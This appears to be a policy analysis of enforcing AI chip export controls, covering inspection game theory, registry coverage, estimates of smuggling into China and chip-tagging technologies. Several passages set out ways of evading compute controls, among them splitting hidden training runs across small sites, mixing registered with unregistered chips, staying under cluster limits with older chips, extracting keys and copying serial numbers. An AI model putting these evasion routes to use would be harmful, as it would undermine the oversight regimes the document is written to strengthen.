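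In the simplest version a smuggler gains G if nobody notices, pays a penalty P if caught, and gets nothing for obeying the rule. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected result of smuggling is (1 − p)G − pP. This falls below zero once

p > G / (G + P)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the threshold probability of detection is 10/110, or about 9%. To have a 9% chance of finding one of 2,000 diverted chips among a million, inspectors need 48 random checks, compared with 1,150 for a 90% chance. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the penalty.

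| Penalty, if the gain is 10 | Detection probability that makes smuggling unprofitable | Checks needed on a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1,199 |
| 10 | 50% | 347 |
| 100 | 9% | 48 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5 |

The penalty in this calculation is the amount the smuggler expects to pay, which may be far less than the statutory maximum. A shell company can dissolve before anyone collects a fine. If the authorities impose the penalty of 100 in one case in five, and in the other four only stop the smuggler from profiting, the threshold rises from 9% to 33% and the number of checks rises to about 200.

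A large fixed penalty deters small-scale smuggling much better than a proportional one. Suppose officials make 48 checks and the fine is always ten times the profit. A deal of 100 chips then has about a 0.5% chance of discovery, so it is well worth the risk, and the smuggler can repeat it. If any diversion instead costs the smuggler the full 100, for example through the loss of a valuable business, about 50 checks are enough to make deals of every size unprofitable.

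A partial scheme works best when smugglers can't tell which chips are registered. With 90% coverage, 1,150 checks and a penalty ten times the gain, a deal for 2,000 chips becomes unprofitable if as few as 75 of them come from the registered stock, so a smuggler who is unsure may stay out. No penalty deters a smuggler who knows which chips are unregistered and buys only those, because the chance of being caught is zero.

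The argument also assumes that the evader wants to avoid getting caught. Shavit considers an adversary that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A government that had already decided to leave a treaty would not be constrained in this way. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and reciprocal violations among the possible responses, but note that these harm both sides.

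### What to announce and what to keep secret

The simple calculation leaves out the inspector's costs. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and always exposes a violation, and an undetected violation costs the inspector 50 more than a detected one. If neither side knows the other's plans, the only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The inspector inspects 9% of the time, just enough to leave the smuggler indifferent between smuggling and complying, and the smuggler smuggles 2% of the time (1/50), just enough to make inspections worth their cost.

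In this version, raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lets the inspector keep the smuggler indifferent with a 1% inspection rate. Inspections become rarer, but smuggling stays at 2%.

The inspector does better by announcing its inspection rate before the smuggler decides whether to smuggle, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call inspector leadership. If the inspector announces a 10% rate and the smuggler believes it, smuggling loses money on average and a rational smuggler stops. But inspections then find nothing and look like an easy cut in next year's budget. If smugglers expect that cut, the announcement won't deter them, so there is a good reason to set a minimum rate by law.

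Unlike announcing the rate, announcing which chips will be checked would lead smugglers to avoid those chips. If smugglers learn four-fifths of the serial numbers on a list of 1,150 tagged chips, the 230 tags they don't know about still give a 37% chance of detection.

The timing of checks should also be unpredictable. Shavit's chips save their fingerprints at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just beforehand. Inspectors should also be willing to pick the same chip twice. If each chip were exempt for a year after an inspection, the owner would know which chips could be sold without inspectors noticing that year.

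### Random or targeted checks

Checks confined to high-risk countries find nothing if the smugglers buy elsewhere, so inspectors have to decide how many checks to concentrate there. Suppose again that 100,000 of the million chips are in such countries, and that smugglers will take all 2,000 chips either from there or from the other 900,000. If inspectors spread 1,150 checks in proportion to chip numbers, they have a 90% chance of detecting the smuggling whichever group the chips come from. If they split the checks evenly, detection is nearly certain in the high-risk countries, but the chance is 72% elsewhere.

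The best plan depends on how easily smugglers can switch countries. If their contacts tie them to one country, targeted checks find more of them for the same money. If they can buy anywhere with equal ease, they will go wherever checks are thinnest, and inspectors can do no better than check at an equal rate everywhere.

Most cases probably lie in between, because moving to a low-risk country is possible but expensive. Suppose moving halves the smugglers' gain from 10 to 5, while the penalty stays at 100. Deterring them then requires a 9% chance of detection in high-risk countries but only about 5% elsewhere. This takes 5 checks in the high-risk countries and 22 elsewhere, compared with 48 in total at a uniform rate. Each chip in a high-risk country is about twice as likely to be checked, but most checks still happen elsewhere because most of the chips are there. Concentrating nearly all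 checks in a few suspect countries makes sense only if moving would cost the smugglers almost all their profit.

### Chips outside any scheme

Some chips are outside a scheme because its designers exempt them. Shavit would exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research, where compliance would cost too much, and possibly the small fraction of data-centre chips that individuals buy. Other chips are outside because their makers sold them before the scheme began. When Shavit wrote in 2023, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the security features his scheme requires, and governments might be unable to add those features or even find the chips.

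He accepts that this limits the scheme to showing that an owner broke no rules on the chips the owner lets inspectors monitor. Inspectors would then have to use whatever leverage they have to get more of the other chips monitored. Because some chips are unmonitored, inspectors can be sure of detecting only training runs above a certain size.

That floor can be very high. At the H100 speed Shavit gives, the 100,000 unregistered chips in the example could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, so the chips missing from a 90% registry could support a training run almost 50 times that size. Even the 2,000 smuggled chips could nearly match GPT-5's total in a year. These are upper limits, since chips run well below their rated speed in real training.

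An exemption for small users also gives large users a reason to pose as small ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that random checks on who holds each chip might exempt people with small quantities. If the limit were 16 chips, a smuggler could collect 2,000 through 125 exempt buyers. The definition of "small" matters too. An international agreement that Rahman examines would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An evader can stay under that limit with 50 older Nvidia A100 chips, which together are no faster than 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman proposes a second limit on memory, which he estimates would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations by about 50%.

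If tracking of new chips works, the stock of untracked chips sold earlier is unlikely to grow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that the supply chain is concentrated enough to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joins the agreement. If owners retired a fifth of their old chips each year, a stock of 400,000 untracked chips would shrink to about 131,000 in five years. That is still a large number, and owners who wanted untracked hardware would have a reason to keep it running longer.

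### Mixing registered and unregistered hardware

A training run can use chips both inside and outside the scheme, whereas the evaders considered so far used only one kind. Rahman points out that newer training methods can combine different types of chip in one run, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to new, tracked ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator knowing.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. A developer declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ on registered chips and secretly performs another 2 × 10²⁵ elsewhere. The secret part needs only about 630 H100s running at full speed for a year, though losses from splitting the run would raise that number. An inspector who visits the registered data centre will find every chip in place and a declared run within the limit.

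A registry alone would miss a training run that mixes registered and unregistered chips, but Shavit's scheme might catch it. The developer's training records would either include the unregistered chips' work, which would reveal the true size of the run, or fail to account for the fingerprints saved on the registered chips. Mixing could therefore be riskier for a developer than doing a secret run entirely on unregistered chips, provided inspectors check what the registered chips did as well as where they are. Shavit treats reliable checking of training records as an unsolved research problem, so this protection doesn't exist yet.

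Evaders can also divide the work by stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who does forbidden research on small secret clusters, then uses the results in a large training run on monitored ones. Such research might need few chips, so a smaller gap in coverage would be enough. The paper proposes requiring developers to submit the code for training on monitored clusters, so that inspectors can look for undisclosed methods. Software could do much of the review, which would help keep the code confidential.

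### Do large users need too many chips to hide?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that frontier training needs too many chips for their diversion to escape random audits. Defenders of partial schemes can reply with this argument. On this view, an evader who needs many chips will run out of unregistered ones and have to take registered ones.

We can test this using Rahman's model of a developer who hides a training run by splitting it across small sites. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, and ordinary 100-megabit internet lines connect them. With the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange compressed updates. The developer has about two years. The table gives Rahman's cheapest set-ups for several sizes of run. The last column, calculated here from his chip counts, shows what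 share of a million chips a registry would have to cover to leave too few unregistered chips for the run. The GH200 is an Nvidia module about as fast as an H100 but with more memory.

| Operations | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 99.997% |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s | $30.7 million | 99.95% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 1,616 GH200s | $91.3 million | 99.84% |
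| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 46,080 H100s | $2.32 billion | 95.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.80 billion | 92.5% |

The reply holds up fairly well for the largest run, at the bottom of the table. Hiding a run on small sites becomes very inefficient as the run grows, and going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations raises the cost more than 120-fold. A registry with 95% coverage would leave only 50,000 chips outside, too few for the largest run. That run would also be a poor return on $3.8 billion, since Rahman estimates that the model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data centre. For the three smaller runs, the reply fails at any coverage a real registry is likely to reach.

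These numbers are uncertain, especially for the larger runs. The largest published run with this family of methods used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 200 times fewer than the run in the last row. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to far more. His assumption that the developer has enough training data favors the evader. Better methods would reduce the number of chips needed and weaken the reply further.

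The total number of chips matters even more. If there are 40 million chips in the world, the round figure used earlier, the 75,296 needed for the largest run in the table are less than 0.2% of them. A registry would have to cover more than 99.8% of all chips before too few unregistered ones were left for that run.

An evader still has to obtain unregistered chips. Suppose 99% of the 40 million chips are registered and only one in 50 of the remaining 400,000 is for sale. A developer who wants 31,700 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations in a year at full speed, can buy 8,000 unregistered chips and must divert the other 23,700 from the registered stock. About 3,800 random checks of registered chips would then have a 90% chance of finding at least one that was diverted. This developer can't get enough unregistered chips because they are scattered among owners who mostly want to keep them.

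Splitting a run across many sites also raises the risk of exposure, because each site needs people to install and maintain it, and any of them might talk. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure a year, the chance of the operation being exposed within two years would be about 7% with 34 sites and almost certain with 4,706. Rahman therefore recommends combining a registry with whistleblower rewards and short-notice inspections, though he expects the rewards to work much less well against governments.

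A government may already hold the chips, or can order companies to pool theirs, so it doesn't have to buy from reluctant owners. It also doesn't have to keep its sites as small as 16 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 AI chips, and seven of those would be enough for the run of 10²⁷ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100s in one place. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. They call the level at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. For a government with tens of thousands of undeclared chips, a registry with 99% coverage may already be past that point.

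## Estimates of how many chips lie outside the records

The coverage figures in the examples so far, such as 90% and 99%, were invented. To measure real coverage, officials would need to know how many chips exist outside the registry, which the registry doesn't record. Biologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They use a method called capture–recapture, which estimates the size of a population from how many marked members turn up again in a later sample.

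### Estimating a total from tagged chips

Suppose inspectors tag 10,000 chips and leave them in use. Later they examine 2,000 chips and find tags on 20, or one in 100. If those 2,000 are typical of the whole stock, then one chip in 100 carries a tag everywhere. The 10,000 tagged chips must then be 1% of the total, which makes the stock 1,000,000. As a formula,

N = M × n / m

where N is the stock, M the number of tagged chips, n the number examined later and m the number of those with tags.

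The estimate is rough because a count of about 20 can easily be nine too high or too low by chance. With a true stock of a million, the estimate could fall anywhere from 690,000 to 1.8 million. If the registry listed 900,000 chips, an estimate this rough couldn't show whether another 100,000 existed. Getting the total right to within about 5% would require finding some 1,500 tagged chips. That would mean examining 150,000 chips if 10,000 had been tagged, or tagging 39,000 and examining another 39,000.

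This takes much less work with a registry, because every chip on it already counts as tagged. Inspectors can look up the serial number of any chip they find. If they examine 2,000 chips from the whole stock and find 1,800 of them in a registry of 900,000, the estimate is again a million, but now with a margin of about 15,000 either way. Drawing those 2,000 chips from the whole stock is hard, because nobody has a list of the unregistered chips.

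### Counting the chips a foundry made in secret

Chip designers similarly worry that a foundry could make more chips than they ordered and sell the extras. In 2001, Farinaz Koushanfar, Gang Qu and Miodrag Potkonjak proposed a defence called hardware metering. The designer makes a small part of the control circuitry programmable and sets it differently on each chip, so that all the chips do the same job but each has its own identity. The foundry reports the identities of the chips it makes, and the designer buys some chips on the open market and checks them against the reports. If the foundry reported p chips and secretly made n more, the chance that a purchased chip is unreported is n/(n + p).

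A foundry could evade this by copying reported identities onto its extra chips. The designer would then look for two chips with the same identity. In the researchers' example, the designer orders 1,000 chips and the foundry secretly makes a second copy of each. Buying 50 chips gives a 47% chance of finding a matching pair, and buying 100 gives a 93% chance. By the same formula, an order of a million chips would take about 3,000 purchases for a 90% chance. The number of purchases needed grows much more slowly than the order size because each new chip can match any of the earlier ones.

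In later work, Alkabani and Koushanfar tried to prevent overproduction by letting the designer lock each chip and disable it remotely (*Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*). Wei, Koushanfar and Potkonjak instead adapted capture–recapture to try to measure overproduction (*Integrated Circuit Digital Rights Management Techniques Using Physical Level Characterization*, 2011).

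Wei and colleagues used a physical fingerprint as the tag, so their method needs no change to the chip's design. A chip consists of many small circuits called gates. For each gate, the fingerprint records the effective channel length (the distance current crosses inside a transistor) and the threshold voltage (the voltage at which the transistor switches on). An auditor measures the power that the whole chip leaks under many inputs and calculates each gate's share. Repeating this at 20 temperatures gives enough equations to solve for both properties.

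The method was tested only in simulation, on small standard circuits that researchers use to compare design tools. A single gate can't reliably identify a chip, because a gate on one chip had a 7% to 19% chance, depending on the circuit, of being mistaken for a gate on another. A stricter test for a match cut that to between 5.5% and 15.4%, but it also rejected 64% of true matches. When all the gates are combined, the estimated chance of confusing two chips is about 10⁻⁹⁵, even for a circuit with only 160 gates.

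To count the chips, auditors would take a sample from the market, record the fingerprints, put the chips back on sale and repeat. The estimate of the total is

N = Σ tᵢMᵢ / Σ rᵢ

In round i, auditors sample tᵢ chips and find that rᵢ of them were already labelled, out of the Mᵢ chips labelled before that round. With one round of tagging and one later sample, the formula is the same as the simpler one above. The simulations gave these errors for large stocks.

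| True number of chips | Share sampled | Chips sampled | Error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5% | 5,000 | 15.0% |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 3.77% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 29.9% |
| 10 million | 0.5% | 50,000 | 2.16% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 6.34% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 500,000 | 5.04% |

A real audit would probably have larger errors, because Wei and colleagues combined 100 runs of each simulation, while an auditor would get one attempt. If the sampled share counts every chip drawn over all the rounds, sampling 50,000 chips out of 10 million would produce about 125 repeat finds, and a single audit would typically be off by about 9%. Sampling 10,000 would produce only about five repeat finds, and the typical error would be 45%. The errors in the table also vary erratically. At a 0.5% sample, the error more than doubles when the total rises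 from 10 million to 100 million chips, although the sample is ten times larger and should have reduced it.

In *Quantitative Intellectual Property Protection Using Physical-Level Characterization*, Wei, Nahapetian and Potkonjak (2013) pointed out that the threshold voltage used to fingerprint a chip shifts as the chip ages, and proposed calculating the original value from two measurements taken at different times. They also considered it infeasible to measure every gate on a chip with millions of them (a current AI chip has tens of billions of transistors), and suggested measuring a few small segments instead.

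### Why the method misses smuggled chips

A foundry that overproduces sells its extra chips on the market, where a designer can buy a sample of them. A smuggled AI chip may instead go straight into a data centre in China that admits no inspectors, where it cannot be sampled.

If smugglers have taken 140,000 of a million chips, and inspectors tag and sample chips only in the data centres that let them in, they will estimate a total of about 860,000, however many chips they examine. The estimate omits the smuggled chips because inspectors have no chance to tag or sample them.

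Tagging at the factory avoids this error but doesn't help much. If makers tag 10,000 of the million chips at random, about 1,400 tagged chips leave with the smugglers. One in 100 of the remaining 860,000 chips still carries a tag, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 tagged chips and the estimate is again a million. That total is correct, but the makers already knew how many chips they had sold, and the estimate would be the same if smugglers had taken none or 400,000.

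Other problems push the estimate up or down:

- If smugglers recognise tagged chips and leave them behind, the remaining stock has too many tags and the estimate is too low. In the example it drops back to 860,000.
- If half of the tags in lawful data centres stop working, inspectors find 10 instead of 20 and estimate two million.
- If inspectors tag chips at a few cooperative companies that own 100,000 between them, and later sample the same companies, they find about 200 tags and estimate a total of 100,000.

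Checking for duplicate identities fails for the same reason as counting. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites reporting that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers before an inspection. An inspector who could see both servers would notice the match, but the one in China is out of reach.

Investigators could use capture–recapture to estimate smuggling only if they could sample chips inside China, which is occasionally possible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 restricted chips in China Telecom's network because Nvidia's monitoring software was reachable from outside. If many operators left such software exposed, and it revealed each chip's identifier, investigators could check those identifiers against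 sales records. But the sample would include only chips with careless owners, and those chips may not be typical.

The best-known estimates of AI chip smuggling, from CNAS for 2024 and in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), scale up from news reports, online listings or court cases and don't use capture–recapture.

### Why subtraction doesn't work either

An apparently simpler approach is to estimate all the computing power in China and subtract what Chinese companies bought legally or made themselves. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. One analyst added up every source of supply, while another worked backwards from what Chinese AI models need for training and use. Working separately, they reached nearly the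 same figure.

The supply count already includes a guess at smuggled chips, so it can't be used to find them. The estimate from demand could be used if it were more precise, but ChinaTalk was confident in the total only to within a factor of ten. Even a 20% error would be 560,000 H100-equivalents, four times the number of chips that CNAS estimates were smuggled in 2024.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

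In their CNAS paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain number, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible results. Their main calculation multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year.

Journalists had found about 70 dealers and confirmed 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for roughly half to double the 70, or 38 to 150 dealers, and assumed that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips a year per dealer, which multiply to 120,000 chips a year, close to their median estimate of about 140,000. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

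The estimate for cloud-company fronts assumed between one and ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The overall estimate gave a 75% chance that only the dealers mattered, a 20% chance that both dealers and fronts did, and a 5% chance that the whole account was wrong.

The weakest number is sales per dealer. Grunewald and Fist worked out from news reports that the average dealer sold about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 70 dealers would sell 14,000, a tenth of the median estimate. They estimated more because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger smugglers may have avoided attention. The increase is reasonable, but it means most of the estimated chips come from an assumption about a few large sellers. The estimate may also count chips twice if dealers buy from each other.

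Grunewald and Fist's search of three Chinese websites gives some support. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave a quantity, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings implies a stock of roughly 100,000 chips. But few listings gave a quantity, some were probably fake, and the stock on sale in December 2024 isn't the same as a year's sales. Grunewald and Fist treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed.

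They acknowledged another bias, that they had concentrated on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably understated the difficulties. Such estimates can also change a lot. In 2023 they gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for 2024 was about 11 times that number.

### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One is based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip passes through both points. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

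Epoch collected 12 alleged cases of chips leaving lawful channels in 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s, and an older A100 as about a third of one. Almost 90% of the total comes from two cases. One is the prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites.

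Epoch then reduced the total because some allegations may be false or some chips may never have reached China, and increased it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Its median assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about 25% of smuggling is detected.

Epoch's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 25% of smuggling comes to light, as a rough hand calculation shows. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of these ranges give about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's 80% allowance for accurate reporting reduces this to 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000, compared with a median of 530,000 in the full simulation. If only 10% of smuggling comes to light, the hand calculation gives 1.5 million, and if 80% does, it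 gives 190,000. The simulation's 90% range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection alone could account for nearly all of that range. Epoch gives the range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

The estimate also depends on the size of the Supermicro case. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that an intermediary bought with the $510 million that prosecutors specifically say went to China. Using the smaller figure would cut the hand calculation from 610,000 to about 370,000. But the $510 million covers only a few weeks in spring 2025, and the indictment also says most of the servers went to China, so Epoch's wider range seems fair.

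**Chips on sale in China.** Epoch largely followed CNAS here, multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer. It widened the range of dealers to between 20 and 200 for 2025 and allowed for much larger sales between April and July, when the United States had also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

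Epoch combined the two by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the cases of diversion. The median was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

The combined range is narrower than either of the originals, and probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates cancels out some of their errors if those errors are independent, but five of Epoch's 12 diversion cases also appear in its evidence on sales, because the same news reports described both ends of the deal. A naive capture–recapture calculation illustrates the problem. Epoch's evidence on sales contains six cases with a total quantity, so the calculation would give 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 smuggling cases in all, with only one still undiscovered. That result is not believable, because the overlap reflects how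 reporters work much more than how many smugglers there are.

Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk analyst, made a separate estimate for 2025 by projecting forward from the CNAS figure. Epoch compared the three estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
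| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| CNAS plus ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but they confirm each other less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method for half of its estimate. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch thinks smugglers moved a larger share of newer chips.

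On 30 April, Epoch AI added the smuggling estimate to its data on who owns AI chips, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Two weeks earlier, it had corrected an error in the same data that inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was larger than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, so comparing worldwide sales with known owners couldn't reliably reveal the missing chips.

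### Higher and lower figures, and Nvidia's replies

Counts of documented shipments alone are far smaller. The American nonprofit C4ADS found 50 suspicious shipments in trade records from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the $50,000 a chip implied by CNAS's example, that would be about 270 chips, though some were cheaper models. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Servers that smugglers declared as tea or toys would not appear, so this figure is a minimum.

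In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this into about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, equivalent to 2.1–3.8 million H100s. Even the low end of that range is above the top of Epoch's, although SemiAnalysis may have included chips smuggled in 2026. SemiAnalysis didn't publish a chip count or say how it calculated the power. If its figure includes cooling and the rest of each server, the number of chips could be about half as large.

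Nvidia has mostly argued that smuggling on this scale doesn't make sense. In 2025 it told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" because only authorised products get its service and support, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. CNAS's price evidence points the other way. In the cases it collected, smuggled chips typically sold for about 1.3 times the list price, and buyers waited weeks for them, which suggests that sellers had a steady supply.

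After Lava's discovery in China Telecom's network, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that governments, researchers and the media had found diversion of "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", which it called "a drop in the bucket". Nvidia didn't say what the percentage was a share of. If it was a share of all the restricted chips Nvidia sold, and if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, as Epoch's median assumes, the true share could be as high as 2%, compared with Epoch's median of 3% of the world's computing power. On those assumptions, the two figures are closer than they first appear, and most of the remaining disagreement is about how much smuggling never reaches a court.

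## Technical tests: whether a tag stays with its chip and reports the truth

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because officials can't look up where most chips are. Tags could replace some of the guesswork, as long as they stay with the chips and smugglers can't fake the readings. In the simplest probability models, checking a diverted chip always exposes it, which requires both conditions to hold. Researchers have tested fingerprints and signal delays, but only on a few dozen chips. Serial numbers and attached trackers are in everyday use, but there seem to be no published trials of either on AI hardware.

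### Serial numbers

A printed serial number identifies a board or a server, and an inspector can read it with the power off. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors read the numbers on a random sample of chips at each site and compare them with export records and the operator's inventory of each rack. They also want inspectors to look for tampered stickers and check that the equipment runs, because a smuggler can put a genuine or copied label on a different board. US prosecutors allege that this happened with replica servers in a 2026 case against people affiliated with Supermicro.

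Swapping a sticker doesn't change the electronic copy of the serial number, which an inspector can read once the server is on. But the owner controls the computer that reports the number, and a dishonest owner could make it return a false one. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat serial numbers as a quick screen. For stronger confirmation, the inspector would have a running chip sign a message with its stored key, which takes more time and equipment.

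Neither kind of serial number helps an outsider who only rents time on a chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, consider a cloud customer who can run programs on a rented chip but can't see its serial number or get a signed report from it. The owner of a data centre full of smuggled chips could rent them out to such customers without revealing which chips they are.

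### Attached trackers

An attached tracker has its own battery, so it can report where its box or server is while the chips are switched off in a lorry or a warehouse.

Trackers work less well once the chips arrive. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and attackers can imitate them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists building a satellite receiver into the chip as one approach. This would stop smugglers from simply pulling the tracker off, but the receiver would still have trouble picking up a signal indoors. Unlike a separate tracker, it would also stop working when the chip is off unless it had its own battery. Nvidia says its chips contain no physical trackers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips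 para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

How long hidden trackers usually survive and how often smugglers find them are open questions, and both affect how many trackers a sampling scheme needs.

### Keys stored in the chip

The key sealed inside a chip is private, and the maker publishes or keeps the matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number, the chip signs the number with its private key, and the verifier confirms the signature with the public key. An old reply can't be reused because the number is different every time. The verifier doesn't have to trust the owner, as long as the private key has never left the chip.

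A smuggler can keep a chip for as long as an attack takes, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites an Nvidia white paper to show that the company's security system for storing keys is not designed to resist advanced attackers with physical access. A computer holding the extracted key could then answer from the approved data centre while the chip works somewhere else.

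Each chip has its own key, so smugglers who wanted to hide 2,000 chips this way would have to extract 2,000 keys. That is probably too much work for a small reseller, but a government could set up a laboratory for it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries for this reason, and argues that hardware for verifying rules should be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. An attack might succeed, but it would leave marks that an inspector could find. Tamper-evident keys therefore still require physical inspection of at least a sample of chips.

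A stronger option is to seal the chip and a separate security processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip when someone tries to open it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Even if work had started that month, owners couldn't expect the enclosures before mid-2027. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list robust protection against tampering among the unsolved research problems in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report from a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

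### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A fingerprint doesn't depend on a secret that someone could extract. Tee and Happel propose recording each chip's fingerprint before sale and having the chip repeat the measurement whenever a verifier asks.

The method makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. An H200 has 132 of these units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each unit records the number it finds in the counter, which shows the order of arrival. Tiny manufacturing differences make some units on a given chip tend to arrive earlier than others. After many rounds, the recorded numbers form the fingerprint.

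If each chip had only one fingerprint, an owner could save it and send it again after moving the chip. So the verifier sends a number called a seed, which decides which part of each unit races and how long it waits first. Tee and Happel ran 16 seeds on eight chips and confirmed that the same chip gives a different fingerprint for every seed.

The main test used 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. The program ran ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and the other two as the later check. Matching each check to the closest record identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Taking the better match from a pair of runs removed all the errors, but because the test was small, the interval for that result still goes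 down to 98.5%.

An error rate of 1.5%, the upper end of this interval, would mean 15,000 misidentified chips in a million. The smugglers in the running example took only 2,000. Repeating the measurement should help, and Tee and Happel expect a larger stock to need more runs per chip. But they tested only 24 chips, and a registry of a million would contain many more close matches.

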